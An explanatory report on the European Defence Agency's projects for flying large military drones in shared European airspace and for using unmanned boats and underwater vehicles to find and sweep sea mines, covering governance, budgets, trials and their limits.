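# European Defence Agency Projects on Unmanned Aircraft and Unmanned Maritime Systems

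## What the European Defence Agency does and why it took up unmanned systems

The European Defence Agency (EDA) is the European Union body through which national defence ministries plan and pay for joint military research and equipment projects. EU governments founded it in 2004, and it is based in Brussels. Since the late 2000s it has run two long lines of work on unmanned vehicles. The first aims to let large military drones fly in the same airspace as airliners. The second aims to use unmanned boats and underwater vehicles against mines, so that crewed ships can stay out of minefields. The official terms are remotely piloted aircraft systems (RPAS), which include the aircraft, its ground control station and the data links between them, and unmanned maritime systems (UMS). The agency has since moved on to autonomy and artificial intelligence more generally, with an Action Plan on Autonomous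 Systems in 2024 and a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025.

### Who steers the agency and who pays

EDA's member states make its decisions through a Steering Board, under the agency's present statute, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015). Each participating government sends one representative, who has authority to commit that government. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a seat but no vote. Defence ministers normally meet in this board at least twice a year, and the board can also bring together the national research directors, armaments directors or capability directors. The EU's foreign policy chief, at present Kaja Kallas, heads the agency, and a chief executive runs it from day to day. The 2015 statute left Denmark out, but the list of participating states beside the European Defence Agency's *Latest news* (2026) now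 includes all 27 EU members.

Most decisions need only a qualified majority, the weighted vote that the EU uses elsewhere. But if a government declares that it opposes a decision for "important and stated reasons of national policy", no vote takes place. The matter may then go to the Council, where ministers must agree unanimously. Each member therefore has something close to a veto. The annual budget needs unanimity in any case.

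The agency's general budget covers staff, meetings and studies, and each state contributes in proportion to its national income. In 2025 it came to €56.69 million, with a staff of 212, according to the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The same report projects the members' combined defence spending that year at €381 billion, so the general budget amounted to about 15 cents in every €1,000. Most project money comes from separate "ad hoc" budgets, which only the states joining a given project fund. These held €243.45 million in 2025, counting only the cash that EDA itself managed, and the agency had 87 ad hoc projects, 52 of them in research. Ministers have since set the general budget for 2027 at €78 million, 8.7% above the 2026 figure, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026).

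The limits on EDA's powers matter more than the money involved. Its statute twice reserves the "competences of Member States in defence matters". EDA can help ministries write a common requirement for a drone, but no ministry has to adopt it. Governments decide whether to buy the equipment, and their armed forces own it. The Action Plan on Autonomous Systems is not binding either.

The European Defence Agency (EDA) can buy some equipment for its member states. Its statute allows it to award public contracts for a group of states, and in 2025 it ordered flame-retardant flight suits for Austria, Cyprus and Slovenia. Buying a drone that still has to be developed is a very different task. In *Shelter from the swarm* (2026), an issue of the agency's magazine, Giuseppe Dello Stritto, who heads its land and logistics unit, said of loitering munitions that EDA lacked the engineering, test centres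 and contracting power to act as a buyer. In May 2026, as the European Defence Agency (2026) announced, ministers backed a procurement centre for contracted services and off-the-shelf equipment. They approved the next phase of strengthening the agency that September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts defence spending for Ukraine as air defence demand escalates* (2026). The new centre came far too late for the projects of 2009 and 2010.

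### How a joint project starts

Research ideas tend to come up in expert groups called "CapTechs", of which EDA now has 15. In these groups, national experts, companies and research institutes discuss possible projects under a moderator from the agency. An idea that finds backers then takes one of two legal routes, which differ mainly in whether a government that does nothing is included in the project.

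In a Category A project, every member is presumed to take part and contribute unless it opts out. A government or EDA's chief executive submits the project to the Steering Board, which must approve it before it can start.

Member states opt in to a Category B project. One or more governments inform the board that they intend to work together. They must also tell the other members early enough that those members can express an interest, but the founding governments decide who joins. The project then counts as an EDA project unless the board objects within a month. A state that wants to join later needs the consent of the states already paying, which have two months to decide. *European Defence Agency (EDA)*, from dirs.be, defines a Category B research project as one financed by at least two states and carried out by institutes and companies from those states.

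In both categories the participants pay and settle the budget among themselves. Outsiders such as Norway can join either kind.

The two early unmanned projects show how this works in practice. They began under the agency's founding act of 2004, though EDA was already using the A and B labels by then. The UMS programme, its joint research on unmanned vehicles at sea, was Category A. Despite the presumption of general participation, only ten member states, fewer than half, signed, along with Norway. Each signatory funded only the projects it chose, and its access to the results depended on what it funded. The European Defence Agency's *UMS Methodology and Coordination Roadmap* (2011) calls this arrangement "asymmetric" and acknowledges that it could fragment the programme. On that description, a Category A programme can closely resemble a set of Category B projects under a shared committee.

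MIDCAS, a project on collision avoidance for drones, was more exclusive. Sweden led it, with France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and all eleven companies in the consortium came from those five countries. This fits the pattern of a Category B project, although the RPAS fact sheet that the European Defence Agency updated in January 2015 does not list a category for MIDCAS.

### How the two lines of work began

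The maritime work is better documented than the work on aircraft. In April 2008 the Steering Board, meeting as research directors, agreed on 22 common research priorities, including uninhabited maritime systems, "especially underwater systems". A network of naval experts listed the technologies that such vehicles would need, whatever their mission. The same year, the member states named urgent gaps in their military capabilities, including mine countermeasures (finding, identifying and disposing of sea mines).

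EDA noticed the overlap and brought the two groups of experts together. They concluded that research was necessary, in some cases immediately, because several countries already had national plans. A second workshop set up 15 working groups to define the technical content and the cost. Defence ministers accepted the agency's Category A proposal in November 2009, states declared their interest in June 2010, and ministers signed the arrangement that December. The process took two years and eight months from being made a priority to signature.

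Money was one reason to cooperate. The roadmap cites "severe defence budget cuts" and presents joint research as a way to share cost and risk. But the partners' military requirements and industrial ambitions differed so much that the programme ruled out a single European family of vehicles from the outset. It aimed instead for a "system of systems", in which boats and submersibles from different countries would work together through common interfaces. The agency could only recommend these interfaces. Governments and manufacturers would have to adopt them, and the manufacturers had signed no agreement. According to the roadmap, the recommendation would probably have no effect without the manufacturers.

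EDA's work on unmanned aircraft began with a project, MIDCAS, in 2009, and the political framework came later. Drones had proved useful in recent military operations, especially for surveillance, and EDA also saw civil uses, from firefighting to border control. To reach the places where they had to work, drones needed access to non-segregated airspace, which is shared with other traffic. Europe had no common rules allowing this, so they flew in blocks of airspace closed to other aircraft. In 2010 EDA began working with the European Space Agency on satellite links for controlling drones, and a joint demonstration project followed in 2012.

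The endorsement came at the end of 2013. In November the Steering Board approved a Common Staff Target, a first statement of military needs, for a future European drone of the MALE class (medium-altitude long-endurance, the size of the American Reaper or the Israeli Heron TP). EDA opened a joint research programme on RPAS in the same month. In December the European Council, where heads of state and government meet, highlighted RPAS as an EDA "pioneer project", the agency's label for work that could serve military and civil users at once. It had four pillars:

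- air traffic integration, so that military drones could use shared airspace;
- airworthiness certification, the official finding that an aircraft is safe to fly;
- the future European MALE drone, for which Germany, France and Italy began to draft common requirements;
- cooperation among the armed forces that flew such drones or soon would, through a user community of seven states.

Less of the November 2013 research programme was new than its label suggests. The 2015 fact sheet lists MIDCAS under it, although MIDCAS had started four years earlier. The sheet has no budget figure, so it is hard to tell how much money the endorsement added, but it did add political weight and tied the airspace problem to an industrial one. EDA estimated that sensors and data processing made up more than half the cost of building a complex surveillance drone, and it feared that Europe would come to depend on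 foreign suppliers for them. Building drones in Europe would have done little to solve that problem if they could not fly across Europe.

### Remotely piloted, automated, autonomous

People use terms such as "remotely piloted" loosely. A remotely piloted lawnmower, for example, is one that a person on the terrace steers with a handset and a camera feed, choosing every turn.

An automated mower mows its stripes without anyone steering. It reverses when its bumper touches something and drives to the charger when its battery is down to a fifth. An engineer set these responses in advance, and the same trigger always produces the same response.

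An autonomous mower has a task, such as cutting the lawn by evening, and selects among ways of doing it. If there is a paddling pool on the grass and rain is on the way, it might mow the far side first, leave an uncut ring around the pool and return after the shower, without anyone having specified that sequence in advance.

An automated system carries out a preset response, while an autonomous one selects among actions as conditions change. The boundary is blurry because an engineer also programmed how the third mower chooses, and because official definitions differ. Agency publications sometimes describe automation as autonomy. EDA's "Enhanced RPAS Autonomy" project dealt with automatic take-off and landing, automatic taxiing and emergency recovery, all of which the fact sheet describes as automation. The 2026 magazine describes Themis, a tracked ground robot from the Estonian firm Milrem,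 as autonomous when it follows a series of waypoints or returns to base, although this is automation like the second mower's.

The difference matters to whoever must approve the machine. A tester can check preset responses one by one, but with a system that selects its own actions, the tester must also allow for situations that nobody anticipated.

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate how mature a technology is on a nine-step scale that NASA developed. At level 1 there is only a basic principle. At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the finished system has been proven in use. The mower would reach level 4 on a workbench, level 6 on a test lawn with a pool on it, and level 9 after a season in customers' gardens.

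The scale is useful but easy to read too much into. "Relevant environment" is a broad term that might cover both a sheltered bay with dummy mines and a tidal strait in winter. A component at level 6 is also weak evidence that the whole vehicle is mature. And because the scale measures only technology, a collision-avoidance unit can reach level 6 before any regulator has agreed to let an aircraft rely on it. For EDA's research, the last steps also depend on a ministry deciding to buy.

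### When the operator is out of reach

Signal delay is a difficulty for both lines of work. A drone far beyond the horizon typically receives its commands through a satellite. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, a signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up and back down, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. The camera picture takes that long to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command takes as long to get back, so the drone responds about half a second late, not counting the pilot's reaction time. This delay hardly matters for a change of course, but it might when the drone has to avoid another aircraft.

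Communication is far worse under water. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, so submerged vehicles communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. An order to a vehicle three kilometres away takes two seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another two. Sound also carries too little data for live video at that range. The 2011 roadmap concludes that poor communication under water creates a need for more autonomy in the vehicle.

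Links also fail because of interference, jamming or faults. Even flying straight on after losing the link has consequences, so designers have to build some decisions into the vehicle before it departs. For aircraft, EDA's answer in the 2015 fact sheet was mostly automation, to keep flights safe in "degraded or emergency modes". Under water, where the link is poor even in good conditions, preset responses become inadequate sooner.

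A legal authority then has to accept the result. Aviation has a dense body of rules, developed for aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit. National military authorities certify military drones, as the European Defence Agency explains in its overview of unmanned aircraft, while EDA tries to bring their requirements together and represents the military side in dealings with the EU's civil aviation safety agency. Until the authorities are satisfied, controllers have to clear a separate block of airspace each time a large drone travels between its airfield and its mission area, and other flights may have to go around. At sea, the worry in 2011 was a lack of rules. According to the roadmap, navies might hardly use the vehicles without safety regulations, and this would hold back the technology. The UMS programme therefore included a project to write safety guidance.

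EDA could not approve unmanned systems for use in the air or at sea, but it could fund evidence for the bodies that could. The MIDCAS project therefore set out to supply the technical content, backed by simulations and flight tests, for a collision-avoidance standard that crewed aviation would accept.

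## Flying large military drones in shared European airspace

A pilot in a cockpit watches for other aircraft, talks to controllers and lands the aeroplane if something breaks. A drone needs a substitute for each of these before it can share airspace with airliners. EDA's projects roughly followed this division, with MIDCAS working on avoiding other aircraft, DeSIRE on the satellite link, and Enhanced RPAS Automation and SAFE-Term on failures. Air forces already had large drones without most of this equipment. For these, EDA also worked on accommodation, in which special procedures and air traffic controllers make up for what the drone lacks.

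### Seeing other aircraft and getting out of the way

Collision avoidance is the last of several safeguards. Flight rules put eastbound and westbound traffic at different altitudes, and controllers steer aircraft apart long before they come close. Pilots watch for any traffic these measures miss, such as a light aircraft that has strayed into controlled airspace with its transponder off.

The MIDCAS partners signed their contract in June 2009 and expected the work to take four years, according to Pellebergs, the project's leader at the Swedish firm Saab, in *The MIDCAS Project*. They finished in 2015. The total budget was €50 million, according to the European Defence Agency's *MIDCAS demonstrates progress for RPAS integration into civil airspace*.

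Their system first had to detect the other aircraft. MIDCAS had two cooperative sensors, which depend on signals from that aircraft. One was an interrogator that triggers a reply from a transponder, and the other was a receiver for ADS-B, the signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position. Neither can detect an aircraft that transmits nothing, so the test drone, an Italian Sky-Y, also carried non-cooperative sensors, which were a radar and cameras for visible and infrared light. Radar generally measures distance well and direction less well, while a camera gives a precise direction but doesn't measure distance directly, and cloud can block its view.

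Data fusion combines these readings into one track for each aircraft. The software must determine whether a radar echo and a dot in the camera image come from the same object. An error may cause it to report a phantom aircraft or, more dangerously, merge two real ones into a single track.

The system next projects both flight paths forward. In the textbook calculation, **r** is the other aircraft's position relative to the drone and **v** is its relative velocity. If both aircraft hold course and speed, they come closest after t = −(**r**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**) seconds, at a distance of |**r** + **v**t|. If that distance is too small, the drone has to manoeuvre. It can do so early enough to keep a comfortable distance from traffic, which gives the pilot time to choose the manoeuvre, or it can make an emergency escape at the last moment. MIDCAS covered both, and in its automatic tests the system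 had full authority over the drone's flight controls.

The flights began in December 2014 at Grazzanise, an air base in southern Italy. The team used results from the early flights to obtain a permit for automatic manoeuvres. The team then put the Sky-Y on a collision course with a crewed aircraft, and the drone avoided it automatically, both when using all its sensor types and when using only the non-cooperative ones. *European UAV ‘Sense and Avoid’ Trials Make Progress* (Pocock, 2015) describes flights in which the intruder, a C-27J military transport, approached at different altitudes and from different directions. At their closest, the two aircraft were 150 metres apart.

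That figure is hard to interpret because Pocock does not say whether the 150 metres were vertical or horizontal, or whether the crews had planned that distance as a safety margin. The European Defence Agency mentions "numerous scenarios" but does not give the number of encounters, missed detections or false alarms. It also gives no risk ratio, the usual safety measure for such systems, which is the chance of a collision when the system is used divided by the chance without it.

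Engineers normally estimate that ratio with Monte Carlo simulations, which run a very large number of randomly varied encounters. The MIDCAS teams ran such simulations, but the agency wrote only that these "will allow" them to show that the design can meet the safety levels of crewed aviation. In other simulations, air traffic controllers handled the drone among ordinary traffic, and the project leader reported that the controllers felt confident and had no extra work. The flights are good evidence that a drone can avoid an aircraft using only its own sensors, but the announcement does not indicate how often it would fail to do so.

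A follow-on project took the results to EUROCAE, which writes European technical standards for aviation equipment. The European Defence Agency calls the progress there "substantial", although the only lasting product it names is the participants' experience.

### How much time a pilot would have

The drone has full authority to avoid a collision, even though it has a pilot on the ground, mostly because there is little time to react. For example, if a drone flying at 190 knots meets a light aircraft head-on at 130 knots, they close at 320 knots, or about 165 metres a second. If the drone's sensors detect the other aircraft at 8 kilometres, about 48 seconds remain before they meet.

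The satellite delay in both directions must be subtracted from that time. In a validation exercise for a European research project, EUROCONTROL (2026), the continent's air traffic organisation, assumed a delay of two seconds each way, which leaves 44 seconds. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to notice the warning, judge it and choose a manoeuvre, 29 seconds remain. A drone flying at 190 knots and turning at three degrees a second is about 250 metres to the side of its old track after 10 seconds and more than 900 metres after 20, so the pilot in this example has enough time to move out of the way.

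Real sensors may not detect other aircraft from that far away. In flight tests of three sensors by Canada's national research council (NRC Canada, 2024), detection came on average 20 to 40 seconds before the closest approach, but this varied widely between intercepts. With 20 seconds, the same subtraction leaves the drone one second to turn. NRC Canada called such times low for any system that waits for a human decision. A pilot can therefore handle early avoidance, but the last-moment escape has to be automatic and work even when the link is down.

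### The satellite link

French crews flying a Reaper in an EDA trial observed a delay of one to two seconds in their exchanges with controllers. Distance alone would cause a shorter delay, so equipment along the way presumably adds most of it.

DeSIRE, a 2012 joint project of the European Defence Agency (EDA) and the European Space Agency, aimed to show that satellites could carry all of a drone's communications: the pilot's commands, conversations with air traffic control and mission data. According to EDA records, DeSIRE2 followed in February 2014 and was meant to demonstrate services with a drone flying beyond the range of ground radio. But the drone intended for the flight tests suffered what the EDA calls a "mishap", and the partners had to scale back the project.

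DeSIRE2 ended in early 2019. Its main results were measurements of satellite channels in the L and Ka frequency bands. L band works well in rain but carries little data, while Ka band carries far more but degrades in heavy rain. The partners measured delay, the share of time the link is available, how reliably it holds during use, and how well it guards against undetected errors. Authorities need such figures before they can set a minimum standard for a link. The measurements are useful, but they are a smaller result than the flight demonstration EDA had planned.

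Losing the link is worse for some drones than for others. On long flights, a Reaper sends everything through a single satellite link, including the pilot's voice, which the drone relays to the controller through its one VHF radio. If the link fails, the pilot cannot steer the drone and the controller cannot reach the pilot by radio. The German Heron TP has two radios and several redundant links, according to the project presentation *“Accommodation Validation 2023” study* (Lieb, Schmitt and Horz, 2024).

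### When something breaks

On 17 January 2023, a fault in the satellite antenna of a Tekever AR5 drone over the English Channel left it out of its pilot's direct control for several minutes. The drone entered a holding pattern, as its contingency procedures required, and the link came back. Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB (2023), classed this as a serious incident. The preset response worked, but the drone was flying in a temporary danger area, so the incident doesn't show how that response would have affected controllers with airliners nearby.

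A preset response is limited to what the aircraft can do on its own. The Reaper in the French trials could not land automatically or divert to the nearest suitable airport, as a crewed aircraft would. It had to follow a programmed route until it came within radio range of a ground station where a pilot could land it, which might take a long time. Enhanced RPAS Automation, which Germany led from 2016 with France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, aimed to provide automatic landing and emergency recovery.

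SAFE-Term, short for Safe Autonomous Flight Termination, addressed the worse case of combined failures. If a Reaper's engine fails, its batteries last long enough for the crew to steer it to a crash site, which they can inspect through its cameras. If the link has failed too, the crew cannot choose the site. The project aimed to develop a function that would handle such cases in a "predictable yet adaptative" way. Those two aims are in tension, because a controller clearing traffic wants to know in advance where the drone will go, but a drone that picks the emptiest field within reach has to decide on the spot, which is closer to autonomy than to automation. The European Defence Agency lists both projects as completed but describes only their aims, so it is unclear how far either got.

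EDA has also applied automation to crewed aircraft. In late 2022 it started a project with Spain and Germany on in-flight refuelling, in which a fighter pilot has to meet a small basket trailing on a hose behind the tanker. Cameras and algorithms track the aircraft, and the pilot stays in control as a backup. Engineers flew tests with an Airbus A330 tanker and a Tornado jet. An Airbus manager told EDA's magazine that simulation alone could not have shown how fast the algorithms had to respond. A second phase, with Belgium, extends the work to unmanned aircraft.

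### Flying without the missing equipment

The European Defence Agency's *RPAS Accommodation Validation Study* (2022) explains that accommodation means civil and military authorities relax certain conditions until the new technology is ready. In 2018, EDA and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, drew up accommodation guidelines for the cruise phase of flights in airspace classes A to C. In these classes, controllers separate every aircraft flying under instrument rules from all other traffic, so a drone that cannot detect other aircraft can rely on the controller to know where they are. The guidelines also aim to shorten planning and give countries common procedures for cross-border flights.

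EDA first tested the idea in simulations. Dutch controllers handled drones in British airspace, which was unfamiliar to them, and in one run a pilot flying two drones lost voice contact through both at once. The controllers coped by using a dedicated telephone line to the pilot, although they felt less in control the first few times they used it.

The French Air Force then made real flights. On 19 May 2020 it flew a Reaper from its base at Cognac for three hours among civil traffic, with handovers between the control centres in Bordeaux and Marseille. On 13 December 2021 it flew one from Cognac to Spain and back. Neither aircraft had detect-and-avoid equipment. The flights "didn't identify any problems", according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA delivers final recommendations for accommodation of large military drones*.

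*Accommodation Validation of MALE type RPAS IFR operation in General Air Traffic* (European Defence Agency, 2022), the final report by the agency's contractors, gives a fuller account. On the first flight, the radio was so poor at the first contact with Marseille that the crew used the backup telephone. Bad weather delayed the second flight by about an hour and a half. To make up time, the crew left by a route that was not in the agreed plan, through airspace whose controllers in Bordeaux did not know about the flight. The switch from ground radio to satellite control then went badly, and the drone had to hold for several minutes while the link stabilised. The controllers adapted, and the contractors reported that nobody was in danger. Any workable procedure has to cope with problems like these, so the flight is better evidence for accommodation than a flawless one would have been.

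Differences between national rules delayed the cross-border flight for months. Spain was slow to accept that civilian controllers could handle a military drone outside closed airspace. As a compromise, civilian controllers handled the drone while it flew under military rather than civil flight rules, so the flight did not fully demonstrate a drone crossing Europe under one set of rules.

The crews never simulated a lost link on these flights because it would have been unsafe among real traffic. Evidence for that case came from the simulations and from earlier French flights with another drone, the Harfang. The contractors also disliked the safety method EDA had imposed on them, a "bow-tie" analysis, which draws the possible causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other, with safety barriers in between. It is easy to read but poor at quantifying risk. It also treats each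 cause as independent, which is a problem for an aircraft that can lose its controls and its radio through the same fault. The contractors would have preferred a fault tree, which can represent combinations of causes.

The contractors concluded that one Reaper in a control sector is manageable in low to moderate traffic. They did not know how many drones a sector could take, or what would happen if one failed in dense traffic near a large airport. Separate telephone lines would become impractical with more drones and more countries. Controllers also knew too little about how the drone would behave in an emergency, and the contractors wanted drones added to controllers' basic training.

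### The Heron TP flights and the upper airspace

The next trial used a German Heron TP, which is better equipped than the Reaper. It has automatic take-off and landing and TCAS, the collision-warning system that airliners carry. Lieb and colleagues planned three flights between Schleswig in Germany and Leeuwarden in the Netherlands. On the third flight, the crew would simulate an emergency and then a lost link. The drone would then return to base on its programmed route. This test would have filled the largest gap in the French evidence.

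The first flight took place on 3 February 2025. EDA then planned two more, including one with a loss of communication, according to ASDNews' *EDA Promotes Military Drone Use in Shared Airspace With German-Dutch Flight* (2025). A summary of the unpublished flight report, in Schmerwitz, Lieb and colleagues' *EDA Accommodation Validation 2024* (2026), describes two flights, one in upper airspace and one at about 6,000 metres. It mentions neither a third flight nor a simulated loss of communication.

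EDA presented the February flight as the first in upper airspace, where airliners cruise. Its magazine wrongly puts the threshold at 1,000 metres. According to the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which led the trial, upper airspace begins at 7,500 metres and the Heron TP climbed to 8,500 metres (*German Armed Forces drone flies through European upper airspace*, 2025). Controllers express the boundary on this route as flight level 245, or 24,500 feet. The magazine's error understates the advance, because airliners are at 1,000 metres only just after take-off or just before landing. EDA had also described the French flights as reaching "upper airspace" at flight level 230, about 7,000 metres, but DLR counts all of the agency's earlier flights as lower airspace.

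At higher altitudes, the Heron TP is slower than the other aircraft, so controllers have to steer them around it. In January 2026 the European Defence Agency said it planned more complex flights that year, involving more drones and several countries. By early December there was no public sign that they had taken place.

### Full integration by 2030

EDA's overall goal is full integration by 2030. Stephen O'Sullivan, who works on the subject at the agency, describes this as drones filing a flight plan, flying their mission and returning like any other aircraft. More accommodation flights will not achieve this on their own. The contractors on the Reaper trial wrote that "no integration is possible without the DAA (detect and avoid) function".

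That function has advanced since MIDCAS, though slowly. In October 2022, in the European Detect and Avoid System project (EUDAAS), a Skeldar V-200 drone automatically manoeuvred around cooperative and non-cooperative intruders on collision courses, its manufacturer told Janes (2022). Saab led this project too. The V-200 is an unmanned helicopter much smaller than a Reaper, and the company still wanted to make the equipment smaller and lighter and reduce its power use. According to CORDIS's *Enhancing autonomy and safety in future uncrewed aviation*, the system can propose a manoeuvre to stay well clear of traffic or, later in an encounter, avoid a collision automatically. MIDCAS had divided these tasks in much the same way seven years earlier.

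By February 2026 the outlook for detect-and-avoid equipment was fairly good. EUROCONTROL's *IRINA Workshops* (2026) reports that validation exercises in the European project IRINA indicated that detect and avoid should meet the safety and operational requirements, and that future rules will probably make it compulsory. The workshops also identified gaps in regulations, procedures and training for controllers and remote pilots, especially over communication delays. In September, Unmanned Systems Technology (2026) reported that a successor project, IRINA2, aims to take ways of managing conflicts between aircraft beyond TRL 6, with live flights by the cargo-drone company Dronamics. The equipment may well be ready by 2030, but routine use across 27 countries looks much less likely, given that two of them needed months to agree on one flight.

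The longest recent flight was made by a non-EU country, outside EDA's projects. In June 2026 a Protector drone of Britain's Royal Air Force flew more than 2,000 nautical miles from Waddington in England to Akrotiri in Cyprus, crossing French, Italian, Maltese and Greek airspace in about 13.5 hours. According to sUAS News' *RAF Protector Makes First European Transit* (2026), the Protector's designers aimed from the outset to meet civil airspace standards, whereas the RAF's older Reapers had to use restricted routes or reach their theatre by other means. The announcement does not cover the four countries' arrangements for the flight or whether the drone used detect-and-avoid equipment. It is therefore weak evidence that such flights are now routine, but it suggests that replacing older drones may improve access to European airspace as much as writing special procedures for them.

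## Unmanned vehicles for finding and clearing sea mines

Navies clear sea mines by hunting or by sweeping. Minehunters look for mines one at a time, in four steps. Sonar detects an echo, and an operator classifies it as mine-like or harmless, mostly from its shape and the acoustic shadow behind it. A diver or an underwater camera then goes close enough to identify the object. If it is a mine, a diver or a remotely operated vehicle neutralises it, usually with an explosive charge. Many echoes come from rocks, lost anchors or scrap, so crews spend much of their time checking harmless objects.

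Minesweeping sets off mines without having to find them first. A steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field, its engines and propellers make noise, and its metal parts set up weak electric currents in the water. Many mines respond to some combination of these signals. A sweep imitates them, so that the mine explodes with no ship above it. This can work on buried mines that sonar misses. But if nothing explodes, the crew cannot tell whether the water was clear or a mine failed to respond.

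Scott writes in *Minesweeping comes back to the future* that navies have mostly preferred hunting mines to sweeping for them over the past half century. Interest in sweeping is now reviving. The organiser of an April 2026 specialists' meeting in Norway told Scott that participants wanted both methods, but the organiser's company makes marine equipment and had an interest in that conclusion.

A traditional minehunter has to enter the minefield, so shipyards build it to be quiet and only weakly magnetic. The Belgian navy's new *Oostende* stays outside and sends in surface and underwater drones. It completed its first sea trials off Brittany in 2026, according to Naval Today's *Belgian Navy’s new minehunter tests drone capabilities at sea* (2026). Unmanned boats can also sweep mines. Britain's defence procurement body, DE&S, describes one that tows three small boats emitting magnetic, electric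 and acoustic signals.

A minehunting vehicle must interpret its sonar data, often while out of contact with its operators. A minesweeping boat has less to interpret, but it must produce the signature of a much larger ship and survive the mine's explosion.

### The UMS programme

The UMS programme had a budget of €53.7 million, including €6.7 million from industry, according to Butterworth-Hayes in the agency's magazine. Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden paid for it.

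The partners' "system of systems" was to include sonars, modems and planning software that would plug into any partner's boat or submersible. Most of the projects were to develop these parts, while one called Systems Integration worked out how they would fit together. The governments agreed to demonstrate the whole system in mine clearance and other naval operations. But the European Defence Agency gave Systems Integration only a coordinating role and left the partners to decide later whether to turn it into a demonstration. The agency's later summaries mention no demonstration of the whole system.

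Sources give different start dates for the programme. The EDA fact sheet of September 2017 gives September 2009, but ministers did not approve the programme until that November, and they formally committed their governments by signing the arrangement in December 2010.

Sources also differ on the number of projects. Fifteen working groups prepared the programme, but the signed arrangement listed 14 projects, made up of 11 technology projects and three working groups on integration, interfaces and safety. The total is 15 in the 2017 fact sheet, and a current EDA page divides these into the same three groups and 12 technology projects. The added project was probably a study of fuel cells for underwater vehicles, which Butterworth-Hayes describes as about to start. It might also explain part of the rise in the programme's stated value to €56 million by 2017.

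### How the projects were meant to fit together

Three of the projects directly concern autonomy. RACUN was to build an acoustic network through which underwater vehicles could exchange messages. NECSAVE would coordinate the vehicles and divide tasks among them. Mission Planning would let an underwater vehicle change its own route and avoid obstacles. Together, the three could allow a group of vehicles to adapt its plan when one found a mine. NECSAVE would also keep several surface boats in formation for Modular Lightweight Minesweeping (MLM), so that together they imitated one ship.

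The underwater vehicles needed this independence because acoustic links carry too little data for an operator to inspect every suspicious echo. A slow vehicle can tolerate the four seconds that sound needs for a question and answer over 3 kilometres. But at an illustrative rate of 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes about two hours and 13 minutes to send. The vehicle therefore has to judge most echoes itself and report the results, or store the images until it returns.

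Real links can be slower. In *Performance Evaluation of Forwarding Protocols for the RACUN Network*, Tapparello, Casari and colleagues simulated a modem that sent 128-bit messages at an effective 340 bits per second. Each message takes 0.38 seconds and can hold a position and a short code for the type of object. The one-megabyte image would need 62,500 messages and take about six and a half hours, even if none were lost.

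Many messages sent by sound underwater would be lost. If each bit has a probability p of arriving wrong, and errors are independent, a message of L bits arrives intact with probability (1 − p)^L. With an error rate of 1%, only about 28% of 128-bit messages would arrive intact. Transmitting more loudly helps only up to a point, because echoes from the surface and seabed smear the signal and movement shifts its frequency. In the simulations, the best methods relied on flooding, in which nodes retransmit the messages they receive so that a message can arrive by several routes. Splitting long messages into fragments worked badly because every fragment had to arrive.

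RACUN ended with a demonstration off La Spezia, Italy, in May 2014. The underwater vehicle SeaCat scanned the seabed with sonar and reported the positions of objects of interest through a network of 16 nodes. A buoy relayed the reports to shore by radio. This account comes from a company press release, The Maritime Executive's *IT Conquers the Seas*, which gives no figures for delays or lost messages. The trial is reasonable evidence that short reports could reach shore from a moving vehicle.

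Sending images was still a problem eight years later. *EDA-SALSA* (Dol, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in the Oslofjord in May 2022, in which EDA's follow-on project, SALSA, ran a network of up to 20 nodes. The network stayed up all day, even as the weather worsened and a fast boat crossed the area to disturb it. To move an image, the team used an underwater vehicle to collect the file from one node at short range and carry it to another. None of the attempts fully succeeded. The vehicle collected the image but could not deliver it, partly because it moved past the receiving node instead of waiting nearby. Its communications had not been connected to its steering, as that work was outside the project's scope.

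The SALSA trial also exposed a software fault that simulations and harbour tests had missed. In those tests, vehicles had joined the network one at a time. At sea, two tried to join at once, and joining took much longer. The partners had kept real sensors out of the project so that it could stay unclassified. The demonstration used stand-in messages as "detections" to test whether the network could relay a report of a mine. It did not test whether a vehicle could recognise one.

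The other two projects left much less evidence. LSTS's *NECSAVE*, a short note on the first sea trial, describes surface vehicles from Madrid and underwater vehicles from Porto. Each ran its own planning software, and the system divided tasks among them automatically. The note doesn't give the number of vehicles or describe how the group responded when one failed or lost contact.

No trial results from the Mission Planning project appear to be public. This gap is important because the project dealt with the part of the system closest to autonomy. An automated vehicle might stop at an obstacle, while an autonomous one could go around it and then replan the rest of its survey to cover the missed patch before its battery runs down. Without results, it is impossible to tell how close the project came to building an autonomous vehicle.

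### Imitating a ship with small boats

The minesweeping project has the best record of continuing. Its first phase ran from 2011 to 2014 under FFI, Norway's defence research institute. The goals in EDA's *Modular Lightweight Minesweeping* included generating a ship-like signature from several small sources, setting off realistic mines and keeping several unmanned boats in formation. The partners planned to modify existing equipment for a demonstration, not to build a system ready for service.

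The second phase, MLM II, began in 2018. Polish engineers built towed modules with coils for magnetic fields and electrodes for electric ones. The team could imitate different ships by setting the current in each module separately and changing the distance between modules. A Finnish acoustic source used two pistons to add low-frequency noise. Germany contributed ETMA, an unmanned catamaran 11 metres long and weighing about seven tonnes.

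In August 2020 the team tested the equipment at Aschau, a measurement range on Germany's Baltic coast. Technical problems and bad weather reduced the 11 days of testing to eight useful ones. On one of those eight days, three electromagnetic modules and the low-frequency acoustic source ran together and produced a realistic combined signature. The team tested a separate, higher-frequency acoustic source only while it was stationary. *Modular Lightweight Minesweeping II* (Cleophas, Fardal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the signals resembled a ship's but were still too weak.

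Signal strength largely determines whether a sweep is useful. Far from a coil, its magnetic field falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so the coil needs to be about eight times as strong to produce the same field at a mine twice as far away. A weaker source clears a narrower strip and puts the towing boat closer to the explosion.

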